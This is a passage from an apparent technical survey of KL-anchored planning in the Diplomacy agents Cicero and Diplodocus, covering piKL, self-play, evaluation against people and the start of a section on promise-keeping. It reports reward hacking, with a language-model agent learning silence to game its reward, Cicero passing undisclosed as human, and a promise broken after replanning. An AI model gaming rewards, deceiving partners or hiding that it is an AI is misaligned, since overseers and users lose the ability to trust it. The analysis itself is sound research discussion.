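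| λ = 0.3 | 66% | 27% | 7% | 11.7% | 0.004 |
| λ = 0.03 | 23% | 31% | 46% | 15.8% | 0.83 |
| λ = 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 20.0% | 3.0 |

Bakhtin and colleagues explain the anchor strength, λ, as the advantage in expected score that multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by $e$, or about 2.7. At λ = 0.03, that advantage is three percentage points. The third action's expected score is ten points higher than the first's, so its odds against the first rise by a factor of $e^{10/3}$, or about 28, from 1:14 to 2:1.

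If the anchor gave every action the same probability, the method would amount to a quantal response equilibrium, an economic model in which people make mistakes but make bigger ones less often. Jacob and colleagues describe piKL as a generalisation of this model that also accounts for which actions people tend to choose.

### All the players at once

A player's expected scores depend on what the others do, and the others are planning too. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round, it calculates every player's best penalised policy against the others' average policies so far, then adds the result to that player's own average:

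$$\pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

Here $\pi^{\Delta t}$ is the new policy from round $t$, and the average is the prediction.

The Vienna example shows why averaging helps. Italy has promised to support Austria's move to Bohemia but could attack Vienna instead. The table gives invented final scores, with Austria's score listed first.

| | Italy supports | Italy attacks Vienna |
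|---|---|---|
| Austria moves | 20%, 19% | 9%, 22% |
| Austria stays | 17%, 17% | 15%, 16% |

Suppose that, after such a promise, the anchor has Austria moving 80% of the time and Italy keeping its word 90% of the time. With λ = 0.003, Italy first responds to Austria's likely departure by attacking almost every time. Austria's best response is to stay, which makes supporting more attractive to Italy, so Austria wants to move again. This cycle would repeat without averaging, but with it they settle on Austria moving about 38% of the time and Italy attacking about 40% of the time. At λ = 0.03 the anchor has more influence, and Austria moves 86% of the time while Italy attacks 20% of the time.

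Cicero uses piKL, rather than a separate lie detector, to assess the messages it receives. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, piKL predicts both what people usually do after such a message and whether the sender would benefit from doing something else. In the example, planning at λ = 0.03 doubles the predicted chance of an attack from 10% to 20%, solely because attacking would benefit Italy. This fits the evidence that players save their lies for decisive moments, although the estimate would rise just as much if Italy were honest.

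### Players of different types

A planner with a single anchor strength, λ, models every player as equally attached to the usual moves. In their 2022 work on no-press games, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a range and called the result DiL-piKL. In each round, the planner draws a λ at random for each player. Each λ can be seen as a type of player, ranging from those who follow habit (high λ) to those who calculate (low λ), and no player knows the others' types.

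Cicero uses six equally likely values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the example with three actions, averaging over these values gives the actions probabilities of 25%, 15% and 60%. A single λ of about 0.024 also gives the third action 60%, but gives the first only 14%. The mixture therefore assigns a higher probability to a player making the ordinary move even though a much better one is available.

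The Cicero team scaled λ roughly in proportion to how much a player's estimated score could vary by the next turn, because they had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when the position is volatile. They also multiplied λ by ten on the first turn to get the variety of openings that people play.

Cicero chooses its own action differently. It picks the single action with the highest value of

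$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i)$$

with λ = 0.003. In the three-action example, the third action would need an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over the first to be chosen. A player with λ = 0.3 would need an advantage of 79 points to make the two equally likely. The anchor therefore affects Cicero's predictions of other people much more than its own moves. Its main effect on those moves is to break near-ties in favour of what Cicero's conversations would lead people to expect.

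Imitation policies blunder more than people do, so if Cicero had modeled its opponents as pure imitation policies and played the best response, its plans could have relied on blunders that people wouldn't make. Using low anchor strengths for everyone would cause the opposite problem, because the planner would predict that people follow conventions they have never learned.

### Keeping self-play near the anchor

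piKL looks only one turn ahead, so it depends on a value function. The human records have too few endings to train a good one, and ordinary self-play would train it on non-human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a form of piKL inside self-play as well.

On each turn of a simulated game, the program calculated a penalised policy for all seven players, with λ = 0.03. It trained the value function toward the average score expected under that policy, and a second network to predict the policy. It then drew an action for each player and continued from the new position. The resulting value function estimates how a game will go among players who are better than the imitation policy but still play much like it.

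The anchor stayed fixed throughout. Agents that Bakhtin and colleagues started from human play but trained without a penalty drifted away from it. Regularly moving the anchor to the latest policy would also weaken the restraint. If the scores don't change, one round of planning gives a policy proportional to $\tau e^{Q/\lambda}$, and a second round anchored to that policy gives one proportional to $\tau e^{2Q/\lambda}$. After $k$ rounds, the result is equivalent to using the original anchor with a strength of $\lambda/k$. In the three-action example, ten rounds at $\lambda = 0.3$ would take the player from 66%, 27% and 7% to 23%, 31% and 46%, even though each step would be small.

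*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument about training language models. In its experiments, the reward model's scores did behave roughly as if the penalty were weaker. However, the results were better than the argument suggests, so moving the anchor may have benefits that this simple calculation misses.

### Why the anchor covers everyone's actions together

Self-play for a press game is also difficult because simulating all the conversations would take an enormous amount of computation, so Cicero's self-play had no messages. But players who have talked make coordinated moves, and the game records include these moves.

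Suppose France is about to move into either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany has privately agreed to support one of those moves. An outsider may think the two moves are equally likely but still expect Germany to support the one France makes. The first column of the table treats the two players' choices as independent, and the second uses invented figures for how often each combination might occur in press games.

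| France's move and Germany's support | Separate anchors | Joint anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Ruhr | 25% | 45% |
| Both choose Munich | 25% | 45% |
| France chooses Ruhr, Germany chooses Munich | 25% | 5% |
| France chooses Munich, Germany chooses Ruhr | 25% | 5% |

With separate anchors, half of Germany's supports would be wasted, and self-play would teach the value function that allies are not much use. The team therefore trained an imitation policy to predict the players' actions jointly, and anchored self-play to that. For a combination of actions $a$, the new policy is

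$$\pi^{\Delta t}(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

This method is called CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared". Running it exactly was too slow, since seven players with 35 actions each have more than 60 billion combinations, so the team used an approximation. It first samples each player's action separately, then gives more weight to combinations that are more common in the joint anchor. In the example, matching choices would get a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and mismatches 0.2.

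In simulations, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the value function from joint anchoring did significantly better than the alternatives against agents that coordinated their moves. In a population of agents that acted independently, it did worse than a value function with separate anchors. One would expect this if the jointly anchored function had learned the value of coordination.

The joint anchor preserves the effect of private talks on the moves, but it doesn't record who promised what. The value function also has no access to messages, so two identical boards with the same recent orders get the same value, even if Cicero has just misled its neighbour in one of them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero accounts only for how its messages affect the current turn, not how they affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

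### What a message changes

During a real game, Cicero uses a different anchor, the imitation policy that takes the conversation as well as the board as input. A new message changes the anchor's probabilities, and Cicero plans again from the new probabilities.

In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero is playing France and asks England to call off their fight. They compared three possible replies.

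- England agrees to leave the English Channel if France takes its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- England says that it can't trust France. Cicero predicts a roughly 90% chance of an English attack, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
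- England agrees, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

The third reply is a milder version of Russia's false thanks. The message makes a move more likely under the anchor, but planning rules the move out if it's bad enough for the player who would make it.

How far this protects an agent depends on the anchor's probabilities, the difference in value between the moves, and λ. The false thanks raised the anchor's probability for England's move to Belgium to 85%. Suppose England's only options are Belgium and Norway, and Belgium is five points worse. Planning then lowers the predicted chance of Belgium to about 36%, averaged over Cicero's six types. Without the message it would have been only about 2%, so the trick would still have a large effect on how Cicero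 expected someone else to play. If Cicero itself were playing England with λ = 0.003, it would move to Belgium only if Belgium were less than about half a point worse than Norway.

Conversations are also private, so France shouldn't be able to react to a plan Austria and Italy made in secret. Cicero therefore plans with each of the other six players separately, using only its own conversation with that player. Each calculation takes 256 rounds, and the network from self-play fills in the actions of the remaining five players. To combine the six predictions, Cicero samples 1,000 sets of actions and reweights them so that the moves of likely partners fit together, much as in the example of France and Germany.

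The same machinery can evaluate a message before Cicero sends it. It adds the message to the conversation, recalculates the recipient's likely policy, and estimates how well Cicero's planned action would do against it. A message can affect this estimate only through the anchor, so a proposal that sounds very generous gets little credit if planning predicts that the recipient would refuse. Bakhtin and colleagues applied this filter when eight candidate messages differed enough in value, which they expected about 15% of the time. They discarded the worst three and chose at random from the rest. When experts compared a kept message with a discarded one and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62% of the time, so the filter was useful but far from reliable.

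### What the penalty guarantees

Jacob and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, a player's distance from the anchor is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the player's reward. The total score in Diplomacy is 1, so the limit at λ = 0.03 is about 33. This hardly restricts the player, because even one who always chose an action with an anchor probability of one in 200 trillion would be within the limit.

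Calculating the penalty for an unusual action is a more useful way to see the limits. For a player who always chooses an action with anchor probability $p$, the penalty is $\lambda \ln(1/p)$, shown here in percentage points of the final score.

| Anchor probability | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| One in a thousand | over 100 | 21 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
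| One in a million | over 100 | 41 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The penalty discourages rare actions but doesn't rule them out unless the anchor gives them a probability of exactly zero. It also grows slowly as actions become rarer. A one-in-a-million action is 50,000 times rarer than one with a probability of 5%, but its penalty is less than five times as large. At the penalty strength Cicero uses for its own moves, a one-in-a-million action is worth choosing if it gains five points over a common one.

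Cicero also limits itself to considering 35 actions for each player. It samples 30 from the anchor, adds up to 30 suggestions from the self-play network, and keeps the 35 most likely under the anchor. This usually excludes very strange actions, however good they are. Some of Cicero's resemblance to human players may therefore come from this list rather than from the penalty, although earlier Diplomacy agents also chose from human-derived lists and still predicted human moves poorly.

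### An imitation of people is not the people

Another problem with the penalty is that it can only measure an agent's distance from a model of people, while designers want the agent to stay close to the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be very close to the model and infinitely far from the people the model imitates.

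Suppose people never give a certain order, but the imitation policy gives it a probability of 1%. The policy still predicts people almost perfectly, since their divergence from it, which imitation training reduces, is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the policy exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes gives an order they never give. A planner can make this worse by choosing that order much more often than 1% of the time.

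Cohen and colleagues argue that this is most likely in new situations. Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. One possible explanation is that people behave as they always have until some new event happens, and then maximise their score. Because the event hasn't happened yet, this explanation fits past records as well as the ordinary one does, so the imitator must give it some probability. If describing the extra rule takes $\Delta$ bits, an agent can switch to nearly optimal play after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits, however long play continues and whatever people would have done.

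More data would help very little. According to the theorem, the simplest events that have never happened become more complicated only extremely slowly as the records grow.

They also tested the idea with Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward if the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the anchor. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the agent half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used little because silence had become the likely continuation. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently.

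A budget of 10 is loose enough that an agent can always do something the anchor does once in about 22,000 conversations. When another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time. At λ = 0.003, a distance of 10 would lower Cicero's score by only three percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the idealised imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment supports only parts of the theory. The silence was simple and well rewarded, but the reward was not the reason for its simplicity, as it would have to be for the theorem to apply. Cicero is also in a safer position than the teacher because its reward is the game score, which is what a player wants, and its short list of actions excludes most oddities. But Diplomacy constantly produces new situations, where the anchor has the least relevant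 data behind it, so its resemblance to people is least certain.

They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models give an order 4%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it zero, and no agent with a finite penalty can choose it. As long as the set contains the correct model, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, provides the theory and shows that these requests become rare. As of 2024, nobody knew how to build a practical version. In Diplomacy, asking an expert for help in the middle of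 a game would also defeat the purpose of the test.

### Good and bad departures cost the same

Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has found other limits to such penalties. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty keeps an agent's performance close to its anchor's, while a weak one lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. A designer can avoid this tradeoff only if the anchor or the reward is already good.

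*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes the second approach. It trains the reward model to give low estimates for unfamiliar answers, and reports that an agent can then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. A pessimistic value function might similarly stop a Diplomacy agent from pursuing positions that only look good because of an estimation error. But the agent would still need the anchor to human play. DORA failed with unfamiliar partners because it had learned different conventions from theirs, and correct values for its own conventions would not have taught it the ones its partners used.

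A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies models that learn from an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. It proves that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. This includes penalties for moving away from an earlier policy, which limit how much a model changes but contain no information about which answers are right.

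The KL penalty can do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making a model less likely to exploit its checker. A stronger penalty pulled the model back toward its original behavior, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. *Wrong the Same Way* concludes that the penalty helps only if the original mix of good and bad answers is better than the one training would reach.

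In Diplomacy, the anchor therefore preserves players' mistakes as well as their conventions. If people choose an action 5% of the time because most of them overlook it, an agent should choose it more often. If they choose another action just as rarely because it would alarm an ally, the agent should probably avoid it too. The anchor penalizes both actions equally. The value function may distinguish them if the ally's reaction shows up in later moves, but not if the reaction depends on what the players said to each other. Moya and colleagues get around the checker's limits by having some answers audited for correctness. The nearest equivalent for a Diplomacy agent is to compare its moves with human moves and have it play with people.

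## Testing whether the agent still plays like people and works with them

Comparing an agent's moves with human moves takes the fewest resources, because people have already played the games. Simulated games between programs take more computing. Games with people are slow and expensive to organise, but they are the only direct test of whether people will work with the agent.

### Predicting orders from recorded games

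Researchers set aside some recorded games before they train the imitation policy. They show an agent positions from those games and check, unit by unit, whether the order it ranks as most likely matches the player's. The share of matches is the agent's top-1 accuracy. With an average of 26 valid orders per unit, random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues tested several agents this way on 226 no-press games. DORA, which learned without any human data, predicted 29.1% of the orders. That is about seven times better than guessing, though they call it poor. DORA can't have learned people's conventions, so it presumably got many of these orders right because they were good moves, such as moving into an empty supply centre. Accuracy therefore partly measures skill at the game. HumanDNVI-NPU, a self-play agent that started from a model of human play, predicted only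 37.8%.

piKL stayed much closer to people. With λ = 0.1, it predicted orders about as accurately as the imitation policy that served as its anchor, and it was also stronger. In 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy, it scored about 1.4 times as much as a seventh copy would have, or roughly 20% instead of 14.3%.

An agent can play better even when its predictions are no better or worse. One likely reason is that top-1 accuracy depends only on the most likely order, whereas the imitation policy samples its orders and sometimes plays an unlikely one. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to a blunder that lowers the final score by 20 percentage points. Planning at λ = 0.1 divides the odds of that blunder by $e^2$, or about 7, which reduces its probability to 0.7%. The agent then blunders far less often, but its most likely order is the same, so its accuracy doesn't change.

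Top-1 accuracy also misses whether an agent varies its play as people do. If 60% of players open one way and 40% another, an agent that always plays the first opening gets the same accuracy as one that mixes them in the right proportions. Jacob and colleagues therefore also measured cross-entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the agent gave to the $n$-th order a person chose. (Perplexity, the measure for messages, is $e^H$.) A lower value is better, and an agent that rules out things people actually do gets a very high one. At λ = 0.1, piKL matched the imitation policy on this measure too. If people blundered as often as the imitation policy does, making blunders rarer should have hurt the predictions. That it didn't is some evidence that imitation policies blunder more than the people they imitate.

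A much weaker anchor (λ = 0.001) still helped. With it, piKL predicted human play about 6% better than planners with no anchor and scored about 5% better. So up to a point, staying near human play made the agent stronger as well as more humanlike.

In chess and Go, planning improved predictions of human moves. Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a chess program that imitates people. The version for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% when combined with a search that stayed close to its suggestions. The combined version also won 88% of games against the version without search. The gain in accuracy was about 0.8 points for three-minute games and 1.7 for ten-minute games, presumably because people plan more when they have more time. The researchers found no clear gain in accuracy in Diplomacy.

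The agents that planned also predicted higher-rated players more accurately than lower-rated ones, so how humanlike an agent seems depends partly on which humans one compares it with.

A weakness of all these tests is that every prediction starts from a position that people reached. In a real game, an agent's small departures from human play add up, and after a few game years it may be in a position with few human precedents. Prediction tests therefore cover the positions where the agent is most likely to play like a person.

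### How self-play changes the predictions

In their 2022 work on no-press games, Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on DORA, DNVI and Diplodocus-High at different stages of self-play, using about 630 games kept out of training. DNVI learns much as DORA does, but its networks start as copies of models of human play. Diplodocus-High also starts from human play, and DiL-piKL keeps it near the anchor throughout training.

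DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training went on. Diplodocus-High considerably improved its score against six copies of HedgeBot, a planner built on human games, while keeping its accuracy high. The other two did far worse on both measures. DNVI is the more telling comparison because it also started from human examples. These were not enough to keep it close to human play, since self-play gradually replaced what it had learned from them.

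However, the accuracy figures are for the network that suggests actions, not for the actions Diplodocus-High finally chooses. During training, the network learned to predict players with λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.1. In a game, the agent takes up to 30 suggestions for each player from the network and, after the first turn, picks its own action with λ = 0.0001, which is so low that the anchor hardly matters. The test therefore shows that the agent's model of other players stayed humanlike, but its own orders may be considerably less humanlike.

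### Programs as opponents

Researchers often test an agent's strength by seating it with six copies of an imitation policy. An agent scores higher in this test if it exploits that policy's mistakes. BRBot agents, for example, learn the best response to an imitation policy. Jacob and colleagues tested an early BRBot against six copies of DipNet, the imitation agent from Paquette and colleagues' 2019 paper. They also tested it in games where they drew all seven players at random from a mixed pool of eight agents.

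| Agent | Against six copies of DipNet | In the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 67.3% | 16.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 13.4% |
| piKL with λ = 0.001 | 54.8% | 32.9% |

BRBot looks like by far the strongest of the three against the imitators, but it scored half as much as piKL in the mixed pool. The anchor doesn't account for the whole gap, because the piKL agent also had newer models. RMBot, which had the same models as piKL but no anchor, scored 31.3% in the pool. The piKL and RMBot scores each had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point difference between them could be chance.

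Cicero's simulated games had the same problem, though they included dialogue. Brown and colleagues ran 280 games for each combination of agents, 40 with the tested agent playing each power. Cicero averaged 32.0% against six imitation agents, while an imitation agent averaged 4.5% against six Ciceros. The imitation agent also wrote messages, but it chose its actions and intents by predicting what people would do. The gap is good evidence that planning made Cicero stronger, at least against these opponents.

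Games against the imitators were much less useful for judging Cicero's messages. Agents that sent no messages did badly even if their strategy was excellent, and an agent's score rose almost perfectly in line with the number of messages it sent. Removing the intents left the score the same or better, although experts had found that intents improved the messages. A team that relied on these games would have dropped the intents, one of the most useful parts of its dialogue system.

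Suppose one version of an agent sends each neighbour two careful proposals per turn, and another sends ten friendly messages, half of them about impossible moves. A person would soon stop taking the second version seriously, but the imitation agent would treat its messages as a sign of a strong alliance, because hardly any players in its training records wrote that often while being so confused about which moves were possible.

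Extra messages barely helped Cicero against six copies of itself, but another problem with this test is that the copies share the tested agent's value function and conventions. DORA also did well among its own copies. Since Cicero's planning doesn't account for long-term relationships, a population of Ciceros could also undervalue messages that build trust. Researchers have to test messages in games with people to find out which ones work on them.

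### Two hundred no-press games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues organised a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, which played 50 games each. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, "High", trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and "Low", trained with 0.0001 and 0.1. The other two were DORA and a new BRBot, which was trained against opponents that followed the imitation policy.

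The researchers told the players that every game included an agent but not which power it controlled. To discourage collusion, they paid players by the hour instead of for results. Turns lasted five minutes. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. The uncertain ending helps because players who know which turn is the last can betray an ally on it without fear of revenge. By mistake, the contractor running the tournament ended too many of the first 80 or so games early, so these games didn't quite match the conditions the agents had trained for.

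The table compares the results with an earlier test in which the agents played against a population of other programs. The margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Average score among programs | Average score among people | Elo among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 181 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 152 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 119 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | −20 |

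Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating and Diplodocus-Low the third highest. The person ranked second had an average score of 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher average scores than either agent, but one had played only two games and the other only one.

The Elo ratings extend the two-player formula to seven players and allow for the country each of them drew. Player $i$'s expected share of the score is

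$$E_i = \frac{10^{(R_i + b_i)/400}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} 10^{(R_j + b_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ is the player's rating and $b_i$ is the advantage of the player's country. In this tournament, France was worth 59 points and England −43. Between equal players, France would therefore expect about 1.8 times England's score, so an agent's average over 50 games depends partly on the countries it drew.

Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players.

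DORA trained without human data and finished the tournament far behind the three agents that used it. But BRBot, one of those three, learned to beat a model of human players and, unlike Diplodocus, was not penalized for playing differently from them. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a no-press agent needs human data, but much weaker evidence that it needs a penalty for departing from human play.

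Diplodocus had a clearer lead in the games among programs, scoring about ten points more than BRBot. However, five of the eight programs in that population planned with DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus was playing mostly with programs similar to itself. In games with people, the programs ranked in much the same order, but Diplodocus's lead was smaller.

### Which agent would experts want as a partner?

The researchers also asked three expert players to review the games, because a score doesn't measure whether people liked working with an agent. Each expert received 28 games, seven from each agent, with the agents' identities hidden. No two experts saw the same game.

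| | Strongest | Most humanlike | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent in every category, but they disagreed strongly about the individual agents. The second expert called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while the others thought it was very strong or exceptional. The first expert found Diplodocus-High the most humanlike, calling it "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but it was also the agent they would least like to work with. The third thought Diplodocus-High could cooperate well but kept offering an alliance to players who had already refused or were attacking it.

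Each expert preferred to partner with the agent they considered strongest. They may have valued its cooperation or just wanted a strong player on their side. The experts were also reading finished games, which is different from having to trust an agent before knowing what it will do.

Two of them rated BRBot's cooperation as poor. One thought it could signal well but made its signals meaningless by sending them to everyone at once, and called it very unlike a human. Yet BRBot averaged 23% against people, well above the 14.3% of an average player. At least in no-press games, an agent can do well against people through sound tactics and by exploiting their mistakes, without being humanlike or a good ally.

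DORA's problems went beyond unfamiliar conventions. The experts said it started fights with several neighbours and didn't seem to expect them to retaliate, which fits an agent that has only played copies of itself. The third expert also saw avoidable blunders when it was working alone. Some of these may have been moves that made sense only if the other players were also DORAs, but weak play probably explains part of its low score.

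### Cicero's 40 league games

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues tested Cicero in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero played 40 games with 82 different people, and its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Cicero's average score of 25.8% already implies that it scored "more than double the average" of its opponents. The other six players must average $(100 - 25.8)/6 \approx 12.4\%$, and anyone who averages more than 25% will have more than double their opponents' average. The better comparison is with the average player's score of 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

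The no-press tournament gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Its 50 games gave a standard error of about 4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about $4\sqrt{50} \approx 28$ points for single-game scores. If league games varied as much, the standard error for 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero's result would then be about two and a half standard errors above average, so Cicero was very likely better than the average league player, though its exact level is uncertain.

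Bakhtin and colleagues ranked Cicero in three ways:

- It was in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This excludes people with a single lucky or unlucky result, but an average over two games is still very noisy.
- It came second among the 19 participants with at least five games. By the same rough calculation, a five-game average has a standard error of about 12 points, so the order of these 19 would probably change if they played again.
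- It won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league. Each could play up to six games, and only their best three counted.

The last rule favours those who play often. Suppose a player scores 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% in six games. Those scores average 20%, but the best three average 35%. Someone who plays only three games cannot drop any bad results. Only six of the 21 participants played at least five games, so the tournament win adds little evidence beyond the average over all 40 games.

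### Negotiating in five minutes

The league's turns lasted five minutes, so people could finish a game within two hours, but this made speed a large part of the test. According to Brown and colleagues, Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. Normally, any new message would make it start again, so with six people writing to it, Cicero might never have finished a reply. The team therefore gave each conversation its own machine and let only messages from that opponent interrupt it. This kept Cicero responsive, but a reply to France might not reflect something Germany had written a few seconds earlier.

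Fast games also hide some of an agent's weaknesses. The league games ended after 1908, so a full game had 16 turns with negotiation. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over the 40 games, or about 132 per game. If it survived to the end, that is roughly eight per turn, slightly more than one for each opponent. People had little time to question a strange remark or compare it with what Cicero had told someone else.

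Bakhtin and colleagues say that slower games, in which people negotiate in more detail, would be harder for Cicero. Cicero also loses less by neglecting long-term trust in a short game with a fixed ending. We can't tell from the league how Cicero would do in a game with a day for each turn, where players have time to compare notes.

### Opponents who did not know

The site had given its users a general notice about AI research and told them that some kinds of games included AI players, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against an agent in these particular games. Brown and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected that people who knew about it would favour it or turn against it, which would make the scores harder to interpret.

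After the experiments, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent, asked for their consent to publish their interactions, and offered ways to contact the researchers. By then, the players had spent hours negotiating and forming alliances with what they presumably thought was a person, and they had not had a chance to refuse to take part.

The worry about bias was reasonable. Players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to find the agent in order to attack it, and in later games with Cicero, people lied more often to it than to each other. But researchers can tell people that one of the players is an agent without saying which, as happened in the no-press tournament. This lets people decide whether to take part, though it also encourages them to hunt for the agent. Researchers could also ask league members beforehand whether they accept that an agent may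 be in some of their games over the next two months. Then nobody would have a particular reason to be suspicious in most games.

None of Cicero's opponents sent a message during a game suggesting they thought it was an AI. After one game, a player said in chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this didn't lead other players to identify it as one. Players couldn't see each other's usernames during games, so they couldn't recognise an account's habits from one game to the next.

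This is a weaker result than passing a test in which people try to spot the machine. Someone who isn't looking for an agent will usually explain an odd message as haste, a typing error or an attempt at deception. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped the agent go undetected and that people make similar mistakes. A better test would be to ask every player after the game which opponent was most likely to be an agent. With six opponents and one agent, random guesses would be right one time in six, and the researchers could measure how much better people did. They could then compare games with short and long turns.

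### Did people and Cicero coordinate?

Orders measure cooperation more directly than scores do. In the league games, Brown and colleagues counted coordinated supports, in which one player supports a move that the other actually orders. People averaged 3.51 per game and Cicero 2.60. The researchers also calculated what Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have ordered in Cicero's place, and those orders would have averaged 1.58.

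Cicero therefore closed slightly more than half the gap between an agent that can't read messages and the people in the league. The comparison is a little unfair to Diplodocus-High. The people in these games had negotiated with Cicero and chosen their orders to fit what they expected it to do, so another agent's orders would match theirs less often.

A second comparison partly avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero planned before each turn's negotiations with its final orders, and found more coordinated and effective supports in the final orders. The agent and the position were the same, so the improvement came from the messages exchanged in between. This is the best evidence from the league that Cicero's conversations affected the play. Its average score can't show this, since a strong tactician might have scored well while saying very little.

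The shortfall compared with people is harder to explain. Cicero usually did better than its opponents, so it probably had more units that could give and receive support. But a large power can often support its own attacks, and its neighbours have reason to stop helping it, so some of the gap may come from Cicero's success rather than poor communication. Comparing Cicero only with people who had a similar number of units would help to separate these two causes.

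### Four questions with different answers

Whether an agent's moves are humanlike depends mainly on the anchor strength, λ. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves as well as imitation did, but designers who want their agent to win use much lower values for its own moves, such as 0.003 in Cicero and 0.0001 in Diplodocus. The accuracy results are therefore a better guide to how well such agents predict people than to how closely they play like them.

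Cicero passed unnoticed, but mostly among people who had no reason to look for an agent and very little time to do so. Its messages were plausibly ordinary enough for fast games, but we can't infer from this whether it would have fooled an attentive opponent.

The evidence is strongest on winning. Both Cicero and Diplodocus beat the average person in their games by a clear margin, and the results are consistent with expert-level play. Neither agent played enough test games to show that it was better than the best players.

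People coordinated their moves with Cicero, and its messages helped, but they coordinated more with each other. BRBot's score is a reason not to treat success with people as proof of good cooperation. The most useful addition to these tests would be to ask players after each game, before telling them which player was the agent, whom they trusted and whom they would choose as an ally again.

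## Checking whether the agent keeps its word

To check whether an agent was honest, someone has to compare its promises with its plans and its orders. Asking players whom they trusted can't show this, because people may trust an agent that is deceiving them. The comparison is easier with Cicero than with a person, because anyone running the program can log its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", while critics who read its games have called it an expert liar. Much of the disagreement is about what Cicero's promises are based on.

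### How a sincere promise gets broken

Cicero bases its messages on the action it would take if the turn ended now. But it plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits its latest plan when the turn ends.

1. Planning favours supporting Austria's move to Bohemia. Cicero writes, "I'll support Vienna into Bohemia," which is true at that moment.
2. France sends Italy a hostile message, which makes a French attack on Venice more likely under the anchor policy.
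3. Cicero plans again. The best order for its army in Tyrolia is now to move back to Venice.
4. The turn ends before Cicero writes to Austria again. Austria's move fails for lack of support.

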